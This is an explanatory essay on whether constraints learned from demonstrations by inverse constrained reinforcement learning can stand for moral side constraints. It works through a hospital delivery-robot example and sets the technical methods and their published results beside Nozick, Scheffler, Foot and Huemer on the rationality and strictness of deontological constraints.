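# Can constraints learned from behavior stand for moral side constraints?

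## Moral side constraints and constraints learned from behavior

A moral side constraint is a limit on what someone may do in pursuit of any goal, including a good one. Constraint learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use records of people's behavior to infer which actions they treat as off limits. In both cases, someone passes up an option that would have served their goal better. A small case is the easiest way to examine whether the resemblance goes any deeper.

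Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot and has it record the porters for a month before it carries anything itself. A patient room with a door on each side lies between the linen store and the far end of the ward. Walking through the room takes 50 seconds, and going around it by the corridor takes 90. Whenever a patient is in the room, every porter takes the corridor. The robot is not given the reason. Perhaps the bed and the drip stand block the way through. Perhaps the way is clear, but a porter who has been in an occupied room must wipe down the trolley afterwards, which is worse than the longer walk. Or perhaps it is wrong to use a sick person's room as a corridor, in which case a porter with a clear path and no trolley to clean would still go around. The month's records could look the same in each case.

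### What a side constraint is

The term "side constraint" comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) argued for a state that does little beyond protecting individual rights. Nozick described two ways a moral theory can include rights. It can make them part of the goal, so that the best action is whichever one leaves the fewest violations in the world. It can also treat them as side constraints, which are rights that people must not violate while pursuing their goals, whatever those goals are. On Nozick's view, side constraints hold even when one violation would prevent several others.

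A ward manager can keep porters from disturbing patients in two ways. If she scores each delivery on speed and deducts points for disturbing patients, she makes the patients' peace part of the goal. If she lets the porters go as fast as they like so long as they stay out of occupied rooms, she sets a side constraint. On most days, the porters would take the same routes under both schemes.

Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, distinguishes side constraints from the approach he defends, which he calls teleological. A side constraint forbids an act no matter what end it would serve. The teleological approach gives people an end that they can achieve only by keeping the rule, and lets their other ends weigh against it. A person under a side constraint can therefore know what to refrain from before knowing what to aim at. For example, a porter can know not to enter a closed room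 without deciding whether linen matters more than lunch.

Nozick argued for accepting such a limit even when breaking it would do more good. He started from ordinary prudence. People go to the dentist now to avoid worse pain later, which makes sense because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. But no single person bears all of society's losses and gets all its benefits. If porters tramp through the room all night, the patient loses sleep and other people get their sheets sooner. Nozick thought that adding up this loss and gain ignores the fact that the patient is a separate person with only one life.

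The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* replies to Nozick that a utilitarian need not believe in a social being that enjoys the total. She can hold that reducing burdens is rational no matter who bears them, and that doing so within a single life is the special case in which only one person is involved. The entry finds Nozick's material suggestive but the case for rights less than compelling. Still, even a reader who rejects his argument can see that a side constraint is supposed to be grounded in a fact about the person it protects, which is that this person does not exist for other people's use.

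### How strict a rule can be

McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, use "constraints" for moral restrictions that may require someone not to do the most good, leaving aside duties to family, friends and the like. This definition does not specify how much good a person must be ready to give up, and philosophers who believe in constraints disagree about that.

An absolute rule is one that no gain, however large, justifies breaking. A threshold rule resists ordinary gains but yields when enough is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) uses the standard illustration of torturing an innocent person to save others. An absolute rule would forbid this however many lives it saved, while a threshold rule would forbid it to save two lives but might permit it to save a thousand. A merely weighty rule is weaker than either of these. It counts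 for something, but any moderately stronger consideration can defeat it. The British philosopher W. D. Ross's prima facie duties come close to this, at least on a reading in which a defeated duty still leaves something owed, such as an apology for a justifiably broken promise.

In *Deontology*, Rawling restates the difference between absolute and threshold rules as a difference in the strength of reasons. Someone who believes in an absolute constraint against killing innocents thinks the reason not to kill them is infinitely strong. Someone who believes in a threshold thinks the reason is finite, but stronger than the value of the life alone would explain. A merely weighty rule would then give a finite reason that is at most slightly stronger than that value explains.

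A porter delivering linen on the ward will stay out of the room whether the rule against crossing it is merely weighty, has a threshold, or is absolute. If the porter is twenty deliveries behind schedule, a merely weighty rule may give way. If the porter is carrying blood to a patient who is bleeding to death at the far end, where 40 seconds could matter, a threshold rule gives way too, and only an absolute rule would still require taking the corridor. Most people would surely want the porter to run through the room in that case, so if the porters do have a moral rule here, it is probably a threshold rule. Hospitals have better candidates for absolute rules, such as never killing one patient to provide a transplant for another.

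Thresholds raise further problems. Some philosophers set the same threshold of disaster for all rules; others vary it with the seriousness of the wrong, so that stepping on a snail takes far less to justify than stepping on a baby. Both must explain why a threshold falls at a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an argument that the varying threshold gives the same verdict in every case as a theory that weighs consequences and adds extra weight for the agent's own part in them. If that is right, two people could agree about every possible act and still disagree about whether they were following a rule or weighing consequences.

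Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute. In a footnote he raised the possibility that they might yield to avert "catastrophic moral horror", and Portmore complains that he skirts the issue. Portmore's own reconstruction is that side constraints are absolute wherever morality offers any guidance at all, though the forbidden act may be a very specific one. "Never kill" does not work as an absolute rule, but "Never intentionally kill an innocent, unthreatening person against their will unless this produces at least a thousand units of good" can, because the exception is part of the description of the act. Similarly, "never cut through an occupied room unless a life depends on it" can count as an absolute rule about a narrower act. Whether a rule is absolute therefore depends on which act it is taken to forbid. For a robot, that depends on which features of a situation its designers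 let it represent.

### Learning a reward and learning a constraint

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is, what it is carrying, and which rooms have patients in them. An action is something the robot can do next, such as moving forward or waiting. The reward is a number that designers attach to each step to express the task. For deliveries, it might be −1 for every second that passes. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training looks for a policy with the highest possible expected total reward. With this reward, the corridor scores −90 and the room −50, so a trained robot goes through the room whether or not a patient is there.

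The porters' records can help correct this. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from someone doing the task, and researchers use demonstrations in two main ways. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrations are good behavior under some unknown reward and tries to recover that reward. Applied to the porters' records, it might return a reward function that scores a second in an occupied room far worse than a second in the corridor. Constraint learning assumes that the reward is already known and infers what is off limits. This known reward, called the nominal reward, is the one the demonstrators are presumed to be pursuing apart from any rule. If the porters are presumed to want speed but keep taking the slow route, constraint learning infers that a constraint rules out the fast one.

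There are two reasons to assume the reward rather than learn it along with the constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) observes that most tasks have the form "do this task while not doing these other things". Designers can usually write down the first half easily, but they forget the second half or cannot express it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more technical reason: many different pairings of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations equally well. Porters who avoid the room might be in a hurry and following a rule, or they might be in no hurry and like the view from the corridor. Fixing the reward rules out the second explanation. This makes the problem easier to solve, but it also means that any error in the assumed reward can appear in the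 result as a false constraint.

Separating the constraint from the task is also useful in practice, because engineers can then use the constraint in a machine with a different task. Anwar and colleagues showed that learned constraints can carry over to simulated agents with different bodies or rewards. This is at least reminiscent of Portmore's porter, who can know that the room is closed before knowing what there is to deliver.

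Their introductory illustration is a close cousin of the hospital case. Two bridges lead to a goal, and a lion sits on the shorter route. The simulator in which the program trains has no lion in it, so the program learns to take the short bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the long way. From that detour the program can conclude that, "for some unknown reason", the short bridge is to be avoided. The phrase comes in brackets in the original, and it is a frank one. The method recovers the place to stay away from. Whether the trouble there is a lion, a rotten plank or a landowner who has asked people to keep off, the recovered constraint is the same. (How the program gets from a detour to a constraint is the business of the next section.)

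### Budgets, prices and prohibitions

To act on a constraint, the robot needs a second number alongside the reward. This is the cost, which is zero for permitted steps and positive for forbidden ones. The usual problem then reads:

maximize the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

subject to: the expected value of c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≤ α

Here r and c are the reward and the cost at each step of a trip, T is the last step, and α is the budget. The expectation is an average over all the trips the policy might produce. Published versions usually give later steps slightly less weight than earlier ones, which changes nothing important here.

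Whether the constraint is hard or soft depends on the budget. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if no trip that has any chance of happening includes a forbidden step. A budget of zero therefore gives a hard constraint, which removes the forbidden states or actions from the options. A budget above zero gives a soft constraint, which allows some breaches. Liu and colleagues note that a soft constraint may even permit steps whose cost is far above the budget, as long as they are rare enough to keep the average within it.

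Suppose each passage through an occupied room has a cost of 1 and the budget is an average cost of 0.05 per trip. The robot may then cut through on one trip in twenty. A threshold rule would decide each trip by what is at stake on it, whereas the budget limits only an average over trips, which no patient experiences. A robot that makes the most of its budget will take the shortcut on the trips where it gains most. On a quiet ward those are linen trips, on which a threshold rule would always have kept it out. If emergencies make up more than one trip in twenty, the budget will not cover them all, and the robot will have to take some of the blood by the corridor.

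Designers can also replace the budget with a penalty, a finite amount subtracted from the reward whenever the robot breaks the rule. With a penalty of 30, the room scores −80, still better than the corridor's −90, so the robot goes through the room. With a penalty of 60, the room scores −110 and the robot takes the corridor, as it would under a hard constraint. But it would still break the rule for a shortcut that saved more than a minute.

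Moral philosophy also has rules that people may break if they make up for it, and surprisingly, Nozick accepts some of them. Later in his book, he allows some crossings of a person's boundaries without consent if others fully compensate that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as hard to reconcile with his view of individuals as inviolable, because compensation makes up for the loss but not for the wrong of using someone. A penalty in a reward function does not even make up for the loss, since it lowers the robot's score and gives the patient nothing.

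### Why machine ethics took an interest

Machine ethics studies how to make autonomous systems behave ethically. One of its oldest difficulties is that many moral rules are easier to follow than to write down. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a driver whose task is to minimize travel time. A human driver will still avoid endangering passers-by, because people share unwritten constraints known as common sense. A program has only the constraints its designers put in. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes cars merging on a highway, where the proper gap shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows with speed and bad weather. Most drivers can judge the proper gap, but few could state the function that determines it.

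The porters' rule is no easier to write down. It would have to specify whether a room is occupied when the patient is in the bathroom, and whether a porter may go through if the patient waves him in or is under anesthetic and could not notice. Philosophers have the same problem with much more serious rules. Some of them, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls specificationists, think "do not murder innocents" is shorthand for a far longer norm that includes its exceptions and priorities, but nobody has written that norm out in full. A method that learns the rule from people who already follow it would make writing it out unnecessary.

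Only a small part of the field has taken this approach so far. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews a few dozen papers published before January 2024, selected from 605 search results. It lists seven that used inverse reinforcement learning or a variant of it, and three that used constrained or safe reinforcement learning. Far more papers changed the reward function so that the agent scores higher or loses less when it picks the ethical option.

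Vishwanath and colleagues' label "deontological" is no evidence that a system treats anything as a side constraint. They counted a paper as deontological, meaning that it belongs to the tradition of duties and constraints, if its researchers codified social norms and then had the agent optimize a utility function. That is a workable way to sort papers by what inspired them, but on Nozick's division, a norm that enters the sum as points lost is part of the goal, however strictly it is worded. The reviewers were themselves uneasy about a common type of experiment, in which an agent crosses a grid with forbidden areas. In many cases they found it difficult to see what made the example ethical, as opposed to an ordinary exercise in safety or preference learning. Their difficulty is understandable, because such a grid represents both a patient's room and a wet floor as squares to avoid.

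Suppose the delivery robot ends its month with a hard constraint against entering occupied rooms. The first question is whether that constraint has the shape of a side constraint, which limits what the robot may do in pursuit of any goal and resists trade-offs as a moral prohibition does. The second is whether the porters' behavior could ever reveal that their own rule has that shape, and why they keep it. A yes to either question would not imply a yes to the other. An engineer could write the same hard constraint by hand, without observing anyone, and the first question would still be open. The porters might hold an absolute rule for excellent reasons but work on a ward where nothing ever tests it, so their behavior would not show that the rule is absolute.

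## How a constraint is inferred from demonstrations

The robot's records contain only routes. To infer a constraint from them, a program must first predict what the porters would have done if nothing had been off limits. It can then look for the constraint that best explains the difference between the predicted and recorded routes. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure that much of the later work builds on.

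### From a detour to a constraint

The prediction comes from the maximum entropy model, an existing model of people who pursue a reward imperfectly. They may take any route to the goal, but better routes are exponentially more likely:

P(route) = e^R(route) / Z

R(route) is the total nominal reward of the route. Z is the sum of e^R over all possible routes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

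On the ward, each route loses one point for every ten seconds it takes, not counting the 30 seconds of walking that both routes share. Going through the room then scores −2 and going around it scores −6. The difference of 4 points is the forgone reward, or how much more the porter would have scored by breaking the rule. Only this difference affects the result. A porter under no constraint goes through the room with probability 0.982 and around it with probability 0.018. One trip around the room would be mildly surprising, but ten in a row would have a probability of about 4 in 10^18 if each porter chose independently.

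Now suppose that occupied rooms are off limits. In this method, a constraint removes every route that contains a forbidden step, and the remaining routes keep their relative probabilities. Only the corridor remains, so each trip around the room has probability 1, and so do all ten together.

The same reasoning covers any number of routes. If the deleted routes had a combined probability of p, the probability of every surviving route rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p). The demonstrations therefore become more likely as p grows, unless one of them is deleted, in which case their combined probability is zero. The best constraint is the one that deletes the most probability without deleting any demonstration. Because Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate constraints as equally likely at the start, this is also the most probable constraint given the demonstrations.

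A real ward has more than one rule, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of candidates. The program therefore works greedily. It adds the single candidate that deletes the most probability, calculates what the porters would do under that constraint, and then looks for the next candidate. This can miss the best combination, but after two rounds the chosen pair deletes at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair. With more rounds, this guaranteed minimum falls, but never below about 63%.

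The program stops when another constraint would barely improve the fit. It measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far a predicted distribution is from an observed one. Adding a constraint that deletes a share p of the predicted routes lowers the divergence by −ln(1 − p). For the patient's room, the reduction is 4.02. Scobee and Sastry mostly used a threshold of 0.1, which admits a constraint only if it deletes more than about 9.5% of the currently predicted routes.

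They chose this measure because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, whereas the raw probability of a set of records shrinks as the set grows. But this also means that one trip around the room lowers the divergence by 4.02, the same as ten trips, so the program would infer the constraint from one porter on one morning.

### What the program has to be told

The result depends on the nominal reward. Suppose that wiping down the trolley takes 90 seconds, and the designers have included that time in the reward. The room then scores −11 and the corridor −6. A porter under no constraint would take the corridor with probability 0.993, so the program would infer no constraint. If the designers don't know about the wiping, the program infers a ban on occupied rooms from the same records.

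The designers also have to decide how closely the porters follow the reward, which they do by setting the reward's scale. One point for every ten seconds was an arbitrary choice. Without a constraint, ten trips around the room would have a probability of about 1 in 50,000 at one point a minute. At one point a second, even a single trip would have a probability of 4 in 10^18.

The demonstrations must contain no violations. If one porter in a month of thousands of trips ran through an occupied room with blood for a dying patient, the ban on occupied rooms would delete that trip, and the program would have to discard it. Scobee and Sastry note that it may then settle on a less restrictive set of constraints. (Methods that learn soft constraints relax this requirement.)

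Finally, the program needs a restricted list of candidate rules. If any set of steps can count as a constraint, the best fit always forbids every step that nobody took, because that removes as much probability as possible without ruling out a demonstration. The robot can then take only steps that the porters took. One remedy is a library of plausible rules drawn up by people who know the setting. Another is to penalize large constraints. Scobee and Sastry instead use small candidates that each forbid one state, one action, or one feature of a situation, and the stopping rule limits how many the program can add.

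The program can find the porters' rule only if "occupied" is on its list of features. Porters cross the same room freely when it is empty, so if the list contains only places, the program cannot forbid the room without ruling out those trips. With "occupied" on the list, it finds the rule in the first round.

Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviors that are "infeasible or prohibited", so a speed limit and a weak engine can both count as constraints.

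### Tests on a grid and on people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method in a simulated world whose rules they had set. Travelers crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving to any neighboring square and earning a higher reward for shorter paths. Some squares carried a green or blue feature. The rules forbade a feature, some moves and some squares. From 100 demonstrations, the program found constraints of all three types.

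The program missed one constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The travelers' goal lay to the right, so they would almost never have made that move even if it had been allowed. Its absence from the records was therefore little evidence of a ban.

The program also inferred constraints that did not exist, and did so more often when it had few demonstrations or a low threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions could match the records very closely even though a large share of its constraints were false. A close match between the robot's routes and the porters' routes is therefore weak evidence that the robot has learned the porters' rules.

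In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that the researchers divided into one-foot squares. This time the researchers estimated the nominal reward, instead of guessing it, from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The program was in effect comparing walks with and without it. The program correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it marked only some of the obstacle's squares, because forbidding those was enough to make visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three squares where there was no obstacle. A lower threshold might have filled in the missing squares, at the risk of adding more false ones.

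A comparison of this kind would help on the ward too. Records of the porters' routes when the rooms are empty would show whether they take the shortcut when they can, and so whether it is fair to assume they want speed. The records would not show whether the porters avoid occupied rooms because of the patient's privacy, the drip stand or the wiping, since all three arrive with the patient.

### Rules nobody is tempted to break

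The stopping rule guarantees gaps like the missed diagonal, so they are not peculiar to this grid. Suppose a third route to the far end of the ward runs through an operating theater and takes 150 seconds. It scores −12, six points worse than the corridor. The hospital forbids porters to use it, a far more serious rule than the one about patients' rooms. Once the program has ruled out the occupied room, it gives the theater a probability of about 1 in 400 per trip. Adding the ban raises the probability of all ten trips being by the corridor from 0.976 to 1. The divergence falls by only 0.0025, far below the threshold of 0.1, so the program stops without adding the rule.

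More records would not change this, since the measure of fit does not depend on their number. Lowering the threshold would make the program infer the ban on the theater, but also a ban on every other place that is equally out of the way. If a route through the kitchen also takes 150 seconds, and porters are allowed there but never go, the kitchen and the theater get the same score. With two routes and a threshold of 0.1, the program will miss a ban, however strict, if the forbidden route is more than about 23 seconds slower than the permitted one.

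*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a newer method that keeps the greedy search. Forbidding an unvisited state changes the fit greatly if the state is on a good route, but hardly at all if it is at the edge of the map. The program can therefore detect a rule only to the extent that people would otherwise be tempted to break it. This makes the constraints it learns an awkward substitute for moral ones, because many of the most serious prohibitions forbid things that most people never want to do. Someone who watched porters for a month would see no sign of the rule against killing one patient to provide a transplant for another.

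### From lists to neural networks

A list of candidate constraints works for a grid but not for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. The original method also requires advance knowledge of how each action changes the state. Anwar and colleagues removed both limits in 2021 by replacing the list with a neural network that scores every combination of state and action between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted.

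Training alternates between two stages. The program first trains a policy that collects as much nominal reward as it can under the current scores. It then compares that policy's trips with the demonstrations, raising the scores of steps the demonstrators took and lowering the scores of steps that only the policy took. On the ward, the first policy would cut through the occupied room, so training would lower the scores of steps through that room. The next policy would take the corridor as the porters do, and the scores would need no further correction. An extra term in the training pulls all scores toward 1 so that the network forbids as little as possible. This term serves the same purpose as the earlier restricted list.

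The change weakened the constraint slightly. The network's scores never quite reach 1, so every step has some cost, and a budget of exactly zero would rule out every policy. Anwar and colleagues therefore train with a very small budget. Their theory is about hard constraints, but their program enforces a strict soft constraint in training.

Neural methods soon became the norm. Of the eighteen key methods in the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues, fourteen handle continuous states. Comparing methods was difficult because nobody knows exactly which rules real drivers or porters follow, so the inferred rules could not be checked against the true ones. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) solved this by inventing rules, training programs to obey them, and using those programs as the demonstrators.

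They chose each limit by experiment to make sure that a program that had not been given the rule would break it to earn more reward. This is sensible in a test of learning methods, but it means that the benchmark contains only rules that are rewarding to break. A good score therefore doesn't show whether a method can learn rules like the one that Scobee and Sastry's program missed.

Results were uneven even for rules that were tempting to break. The method that did best overall learned a range of plausible constraints instead of a single estimate. Its policies never broke the rule with one simulated robot but broke it in 59% of test runs with another. In a driving simulation built from recorded highway traffic, they broke a speed limit in 24% of runs and a minimum distance between cars in 31%. Violation rates rose further when the researchers mixed rule-breaking trips into the demonstrations.

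### What current methods can do

Recent work has removed several of the original requirements, though usually only one or two at a time. One of these is the need to experiment. The alternating procedure has to try out policies that may break the rule it is looking for, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by using imagined violations instead of real ones.

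The program first uses the demonstrations to learn how the robot moves. It then randomly alters the actions in part of a demonstration, predicts where they would have led, and keeps the variants that would have earned more reward. If the demonstrator made the best choice the rules allowed, every such variant must break a rule, since otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it. Given a trip that avoids the patient's room, the program would construct the faster trip through it and conclude, without sending anyone in, that something on that path is forbidden.

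The program also uses a condition from optimization theory. If a small change to the best permitted route would increase the reward, a constraint must forbid that change, and a constraint can do so only where the route touches its boundary. A porter in the corridor would not touch the boundary of the ban on the operating theater, so this condition would give no evidence of the ban. An imagined trip through the theater would be no faster either, so neither source of evidence can reveal a rule that nobody is tempted to break.

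On tempting rules, the new method does considerably better than the main earlier method that also works from fixed records. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and the true forbidden areas averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.425 for the earlier method. On five simulated robots, policies trained with the new constraints broke the true ones 35% to 97% less often than policies trained with the earlier method, though one four-legged robot still spent about 15 of every 1,000 steps in forbidden territory. When Zhang and colleagues gave the program the form of the rule and left out only one number, a single demonstration could be enough to estimate that number closely. The estimate of one boundary was −2.98 when the true value was −3, but with another robot and the same true boundary, it was −2.05. Their main method still assumes that the reward is known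 and that demonstrators obey the rule and otherwise choose optimally.

Human demonstrators are not optimal, but most of these tests use programs in their place. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, had people steer simulated vehicles by keyboard and collected 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks. The people never broke a constraint, but the programs that learned from them often did. In a task that required steering around hazards, a program with no knowledge of the constraints had an average safety cost of 49. The method of Anwar and colleagues, in one configuration, and the benchmark's best method both scored 63, which was worse. In a second task, where the only constraint was a boundary, the benchmark's best method cut the cost from 392 to 5.

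Papadopoulos and Vouros got the hazard task down to 34 with a program that does not try to recover a constraint. It penalizes states that do not resemble the demonstrated ones, according to how unfamiliar they look. It earned less than half the reward that the human demonstrators did. This may be a reasonable way to make a robot cautious, but caution about the unfamiliar is different from a rule. The program would penalize entering a kitchen as much as entering an operating theater if both were equally unfamiliar.

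The assumption that the reward is known is the hardest to drop, because the same detour can reflect either a rule or a preference. Shah and colleagues drop it by using travelers who want different things. In their grid, some travelers like grass and others like rocks, but neither group may enter water. The program receives 20 unlabeled trips, sorts them into groups, estimates what each group likes, and adds a constraint only if it improves the fit for the groups taken together. Over 50 runs, it found about 95% of the forbidden squares, and about 87% of the squares it marked were forbidden. The wrongly marked squares included ordinary ones that nobody had visited.

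This does not remove all the ambiguity. The designers still have to specify which features people might care about and how many groups there are. The results also count water twice, both as forbidden and as something each group is estimated to dislike. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the program will classify a square as forbidden when people merely disliked it. The designers have to choose the threshold themselves, and the travelers' behavior does not determine what it should be.

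When everything goes well, these methods recover the set of states from which entering the forbidden set has become inevitable, which is larger than the forbidden set itself. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove this under fairly mild assumptions in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. A careful driver never hits a tree, and she also never gets into a position from which she can't avoid hitting it, so the demonstrations contain neither. If a loaded linen cart takes two meters to stop, a careful porter never approaches an occupied room at full speed within two meters of the door, so the learned constraint will cover that stretch of corridor as well as the room.

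The size of the extra region depends on how nimble the demonstrator is. Qadri and colleagues trained a simulated car to avoid a round obstacle, once with quick steering and once with slow, and the constraint learned from the slow car covered a larger area. This limits the earlier finding that learned constraints carry over to agents with different bodies. They carry over well from a nimble demonstrator to a clumsier machine, which can work out its own stopping distance. In the other direction, the constraint makes the nimble machine avoid places where it would be safe. A light robot trained on the linen carts, for example, would stay farther from the door than it needs to.

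None of this work finds rules that the demonstrations never test, but researchers can choose new demonstrations to look for such rules. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a program that picks the starting points and goals of new demonstrations so that they test the unknown constraint. The program was tried on a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm with seven joints. On the ward, this would mean asking a porter to carry something from one side of the operating theater to the other, so that the shortest route goes through the theater. If she walks around it, her detour is the program's first evidence of the rule.

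## Whether a hard constraint behaves like a moral side constraint

Suppose the porters do have a rule against entering occupied rooms, and the robot has learned it as a hard constraint that covers exactly the right cases. On an ordinary delivery the robot takes the corridor, and so does a porter who thinks it wrong to use a sick person's room as a shortcut. They may act differently when one breach would prevent several others, when nobody can tell whether a room is occupied, or when every available move breaks a rule. In those cases the robot's action depends on its planner, the part of the program that uses the reward and the constraint to choose the next move.

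### One breach to prevent two

A technician has put a faulty map on the hospital network that shows every patient's room as empty. Two other robots are about to download it. One will then drive into an occupied room at the next time step, and the other will do the same one step later. The delivery robot can stop both downloads by pressing a switch, but it can reach the switch in time only by driving through an occupied room. On Nozick's account, a porter in this position would have to stay out of the room.

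Whether the robot stays out depends on what its constraint applies to. An action constraint penalizes something the robot does, such as driving into an occupied room. A state constraint penalizes a situation, such as a robot being in an occupied room, whoever brought it about. Tests of constraint learning don't always show the difference. On Scobee and Sastry's grid, a state was only the square where the traveler stood, so a traveler could get into a forbidden state only by moving there. On a ward, the state also has to include patients and other machines. If the robot is crossing an empty room when the patient comes back from the bathroom, it breaches a state constraint without having driven into an occupied room.

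Planners usually discount later costs. With a discount of 0.95, a breach now costs 1, one at the next step costs 0.95, and one at the step after that costs 0.95², or about 0.90. Under the state constraint, entering the room therefore costs 1 and waiting costs 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85. If the designers set a penalty of 60 points per unit of cost, the robot loses 60 points by entering and 111 by waiting, so it enters. If they set a budget of 1.5 instead, entering is the only plan within it.

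With a budget of zero, the planner finds no acceptable plan. The budget covers the whole trajectory, from now until the end of the trip, and every possible trajectory now includes at least one breach. A side constraint avoids this difficulty because it forbids entering the room now but still permits waiting.

Liu and colleagues define a hard constraint more generally, as a budget equal to the lowest cost any trajectory can achieve. Earlier work commonly takes that lowest cost to be zero, but in the room example it is 1, and the only way to achieve it is to enter the room. The hard constraint therefore requires entering the room, which a side constraint forbids.

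Discounting also makes the robot's choice depend on when the breaches would happen. If the two breaches were due to begin fourteen steps from now, they would count for 0.95 together, and the robot would wait. With ten-second steps, that is a delay of a little over two minutes. People disagree about whether one may wrong a patient to protect two others, but hardly anyone thinks the answer depends on a two-minute delay.

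The simplest repair is to count only the robot's own entries. Waiting then has a cost of zero, since other robots commit the later breaches, and the delivery robot stays out under a penalty, a budget of 1.5 or a budget of zero. But suppose the faulty map is being sent to the delivery robot itself, which will drive into two occupied rooms over the next two steps unless it reaches the switch. All the breaches are now its own, so entering again has a cost of 1 and waiting a cost of 1.85.

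Philosophers disagree about the human version of this case. In *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, Cote (2021) argues that a person has a duty to violate some rights now if that is the only way to avoid violating more later. He derives this duty from widely accepted requirements that a person's choices be consistent. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) denies that people may break a constraint to reduce their own total violations. It proposes that constraints are relative to a time as well as to a person, so the constraint on someone now limits what she does now.

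An engineer can build the time-relative version by replacing totals with a filter. At each step, the filter removes the forbidden moves, and the planner chooses among the rest. The table shows what the robot does in the two versions of the example.

| What the designers specify | Other robots would commit the later breaches | The same robot would commit them |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty whenever any robot is in an occupied room | Enters now | Enters now |
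| Penalty for the robot's own entries | Waits | Enters now |
| Zero budget for any robot being in an occupied room | No acceptable plan | No acceptable plan |
| Zero budget for the robot's own entries | Waits | No acceptable plan |
| Filter that deletes the robot's forbidden moves at each step | Waits | Waits |

Only the filter matches a time-relative side constraint in both versions. The usual hard constraint, which allows zero total cost over the whole trajectory, matches it only if the cost is on the robot's own actions and the robot is not going to break the rule later anyway.

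### Whether refusing is irrational

The filter produces the result Nozick wanted, but that result is hard to defend. *Are deontological constraints irrational?* (2011) describes a case in which almost everyone accepts a constraint. It would be wrong to send a worker to certain death to repair a fault that is interfering with the broadcast of a World Cup match, even with a billion people watching. The faulty map case is more troubling because entering the room would reduce the number of intrusions, which are what the rule is against.

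Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, traces the trouble with such restrictions to a common idea about rationality. If someone accepts a goal as desirable, then other things being equal, it is rational for them to choose the option that is certain to achieve it better. Anyone who thinks intrusions are wrong presumably prefers that there be none, so it seems irrational for them to insist on an option that leads to two intrusions instead of one.

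Scheffler was answering the British philosopher Philippa Foot, who thought the puzzle rested on a mistake. In her view, talk of better and worse states of affairs gets its moral sense from benevolence, which aims at other people's good. A benevolent rescuer should ride toward the larger group, but justice limits what people may do out of benevolence. Where justice forbids an act, Foot argued, it makes no clear sense to ask whether the act and its results would add up to a better state of affairs, so someone who refuses to act is not choosing a worse one.

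Scheffler replies that people understand this question and ask it whenever they face a dilemma in which violating one person's rights would produce better results overall. He also thinks the puzzle remains even if we don't mention states of affairs. It requires only that fewer violations will happen if I act one way, and that it would be morally preferable for none to happen. If the question made so little sense, it would be hard to explain why it had bothered so many people, including Foot.

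A defender of constraints could say that they give each person only the aim of committing no violations himself, so nobody has to care about the total. Designers do something similar when they count only the robot's own entries. Scheffler objects that if it does not matter, from a standpoint wider than the agent's own interests, whether violations happen, it is hard to say why anyone should keep the rule when breaking it would suit him. An egoist can say that he aims only at his own advantage, but a moral rule is supposed to take other people into account.

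Scheffler thinks a satisfying defense could still take either of two forms. Someone might find a reason for constraints, beyond the badness of violations, that makes refusing rational even by maximizing standards. Perhaps that reason would be a fact about persons, such as Nozick's point that they are separate, though the other two patients are separate persons too. Scheffler did not see how to make such a case. Alternatively, someone might show that maximizing is only one part of being rational. Scheffler warns that pointing out how natural constraints feel is not enough, because the maximizing thought feels natural too.

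An engineer therefore needs a justification for the filter from outside the planner, because everything else the planner does is maximizing, and by that standard the filter can only make the results worse.

### A rule and a 3% chance

So far, the example has assumed that the robot knows which rooms are occupied. In practice, its sensors might report a 3% chance that somebody is lying behind a drawn curtain. The rule "Never enter an occupied room" does not specify whether the robot may enter in that case.

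In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers how likely a breach must be to make an act wrong, and finds problems with every answer. If any chance of a breach is enough, nearly every act is wrong, since nearly any act has some tiny chance of, for example, breaking a promise that the agent has forgotten. If an act is wrong only when it is certain to be a breach, the rule almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining answer is a threshold in between, such as a 5% chance of a breach.

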